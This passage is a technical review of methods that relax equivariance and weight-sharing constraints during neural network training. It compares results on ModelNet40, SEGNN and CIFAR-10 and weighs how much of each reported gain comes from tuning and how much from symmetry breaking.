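- Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, learn a separate strength for each layer by comparing its data with transformed copies. They proved that the extra terms shrink to zero if the data are fully symmetric.
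- Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, use no extra matrices. They add a fixed signal to the input, which does not rotate with the object and so breaks the symmetry, and shrink it to zero during training.

The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes in 40 classes, with 300 points per shape and random rotations. VN-DGCNN is a stronger network for the same task.

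| Source of the figures | Network | Tied throughout | 2024 method or similar schedule | Source's newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues, 2024 | VN-PointNet | 66.4% | 74.5% | – |
| Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues, 2026 | VN-PointNet | 68% | 72% | 80% |
| Michaeli and colleagues | VN-PointNet | 67.5% | 74.0% | 79.6% |
| Michaeli and colleagues | VN-DGCNN | 88.3% | 88.6% | 88.6% |

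The last method adds a single trainable weight to VN-PointNet, yet improves it more than the method that adds 7 million, so the number of extra weights cannot explain the improvement. Breaking the symmetry seems to matter more, and in VN-PointNet it lowered the training loss faster and raised the accuracy. The last method also barely changes the time per pass through the data, which is 28 seconds, compared with 98 seconds for the 2024 method.

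We don't know whether these methods work by escaping traps like Xie and Smidt's, and Michaeli and colleagues write that the mechanism behind the benefit of relaxation "remains unclear". In the three-neuron example, the untied student ends at a permuted solution on a different slice, and forcing it back onto the original slice would undo the gain. Averaging its diagonal weights and, separately, its off-diagonal weights gives a = 0 and b = 0.5. The error there is 0.24, five times that of the bad minimum, and the point is still on the wrong side of the wall. A method that returns to the original slice has to steer the network into its good half. Xie and Smidt suggest letting the hidden layer switch to a different rule.

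### How much of the gain is tuning?

Xie and Smidt describe the improvements from relaxation as "often small", and ask whether tied networks have a fundamental problem or merely need different training settings. The gains were also small for Equiformer, a Transformer that predicts the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. When Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues tested their 2024 method on four molecules, it reduced Equiformer's energy error by 0% to 9% and its force error by 0% to 6%. They found larger gains in smaller networks, which fits the difference between VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN.

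The best evidence on tuning comes from SEGNN, an equivariant network that predicts the positions of five charged particles. The table gives its mean squared error in thousandths.

| Source of the figures | Tied throughout | 2024 method | ACE | Input signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manolache and colleagues | 5.6 | 4.9 | 3.8 | – |
| Michaeli and colleagues, tuned baseline | 4.4 | 4.3 | – | 4.2 |
| Michaeli and colleagues, ACE's training protocol | 4.1 | – | 3.8 | 4.2 |

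For the middle row, Michaeli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay on the ordinary tied network and kept those settings for every method. The remaining differences are about as large as the variation between random starts. In the last row, ACE's advantage over the tied network is 8%, compared with 32% in the first row. Giving the signal to every layer improves its result in the last row to 4.0. The 2026 method of Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues reached 3.7, but they compared it with the weaker baseline of 5.6.

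Tuning could also account for part of VN-PointNet's large gain. Michaeli and colleagues kept the original training settings for the tied network and tuned only the settings specific to relaxation. No comparison in the table above shows how much tuning would improve the tied network. Still, three sets of experiments found a gain of at least four points for this network, and the best methods gained about twelve, which would be a lot for tuning alone.

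ACE's other results are mixed. Manolache and colleagues applied it to two networks, SchNet and SEGNN, that predict 12 properties of small molecules. It reduced SchNet's error on all 12. It reduced SEGNN's error on nine and raised it on three, and they call the overall performance largely comparable.

### When the data lack the symmetry

Weight sharing can also hurt because it imposes the wrong symmetry for the task, which better training would not fix. Manolache and colleagues separated this cause from difficulty in training in an experiment on predicting a running person's movements. Up and down are not interchangeable for a runner, so an exactly rotation-equivariant network ignores useful information. Loosening the constraint during training and then removing the extra terms left the error unchanged at 35.3. Training with a constraint that allowed some asymmetry, and keeping the extra terms,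 reduced it to 23.8.

Keeping the extra information makes the network depend on it. In an experiment by Michaeli and colleagues, a network that could use the upright orientation of the ModelNet40 shapes reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for an equivariant network. When they rotated the test shapes at random, the first network's accuracy fell to 14.8%, while the equivariant network's hardly changed. When the equivariant network received the input signal only during training, it reached 84.6% in both tests. Most of the 4.3-point gap on upright shapes therefore came from the information about orientation, and only about a point came from easier training.

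### An early experiment on when to release

In an experiment now mainly of historical interest, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019, *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*) tested when during training a convolutional network still needs its constraints of local connections and shared weights. They trained a three-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data and saved copies along the way. They converted each copy into a fully connected network that computed the same function, with most of its weights at zero and the rest repeated across positions, then trained it for another 100 passes with every weight free to change.

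The CNN reached about 72% test accuracy, while a fully connected network with an ordinary random start reached between 55% and 57.5%. A CNN converted to a fully connected network before any training reached about 62.5%. Converting after about 20 passes over the training data worked best, and the converted network ended slightly more accurate than the CNN. Converting near the end of training changed little. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the convolutional constraint helps mainly early in training, by bringing the network to a good region of the loss landscape.

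The 62.5% result shows that part of the benefit does not require training under the constraint, since starting from weights with a convolutional pattern closed about a third of the gap between the fully connected network and the CNN. The weights also stayed close to the slice after the constraint was released. The weights outside the filters' patches made up at most 8% of the length of the weight vector, against about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. Neyshabur reads the experiment as evidence that convolutional solutions lie in regions that SGD rarely reaches from an ordinary start.

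These results concern test accuracy, since the networks could fit the training images with or without the constraint. They come from a small CNN trained without momentum, weight decay or data augmentation, though a larger network on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. The converted networks are far too large for practical use, and d'Ascoli and colleagues suggested dropping only the weight sharing and keeping the local connections.

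The converted CNN's schedule is the reverse of ACE's, which begins with loose constraints and tightens them. ACE is mainly meant to produce an exactly symmetric network, whereas the converted CNN is free to use position. After the release, its new weights learned faint outlines of whole objects, which were useless alone but improved accuracy when combined with the filters. The best time to share weights can also differ between tasks. In Mori and Weber's model with correlated positions, the locally connected network was ahead early in training.
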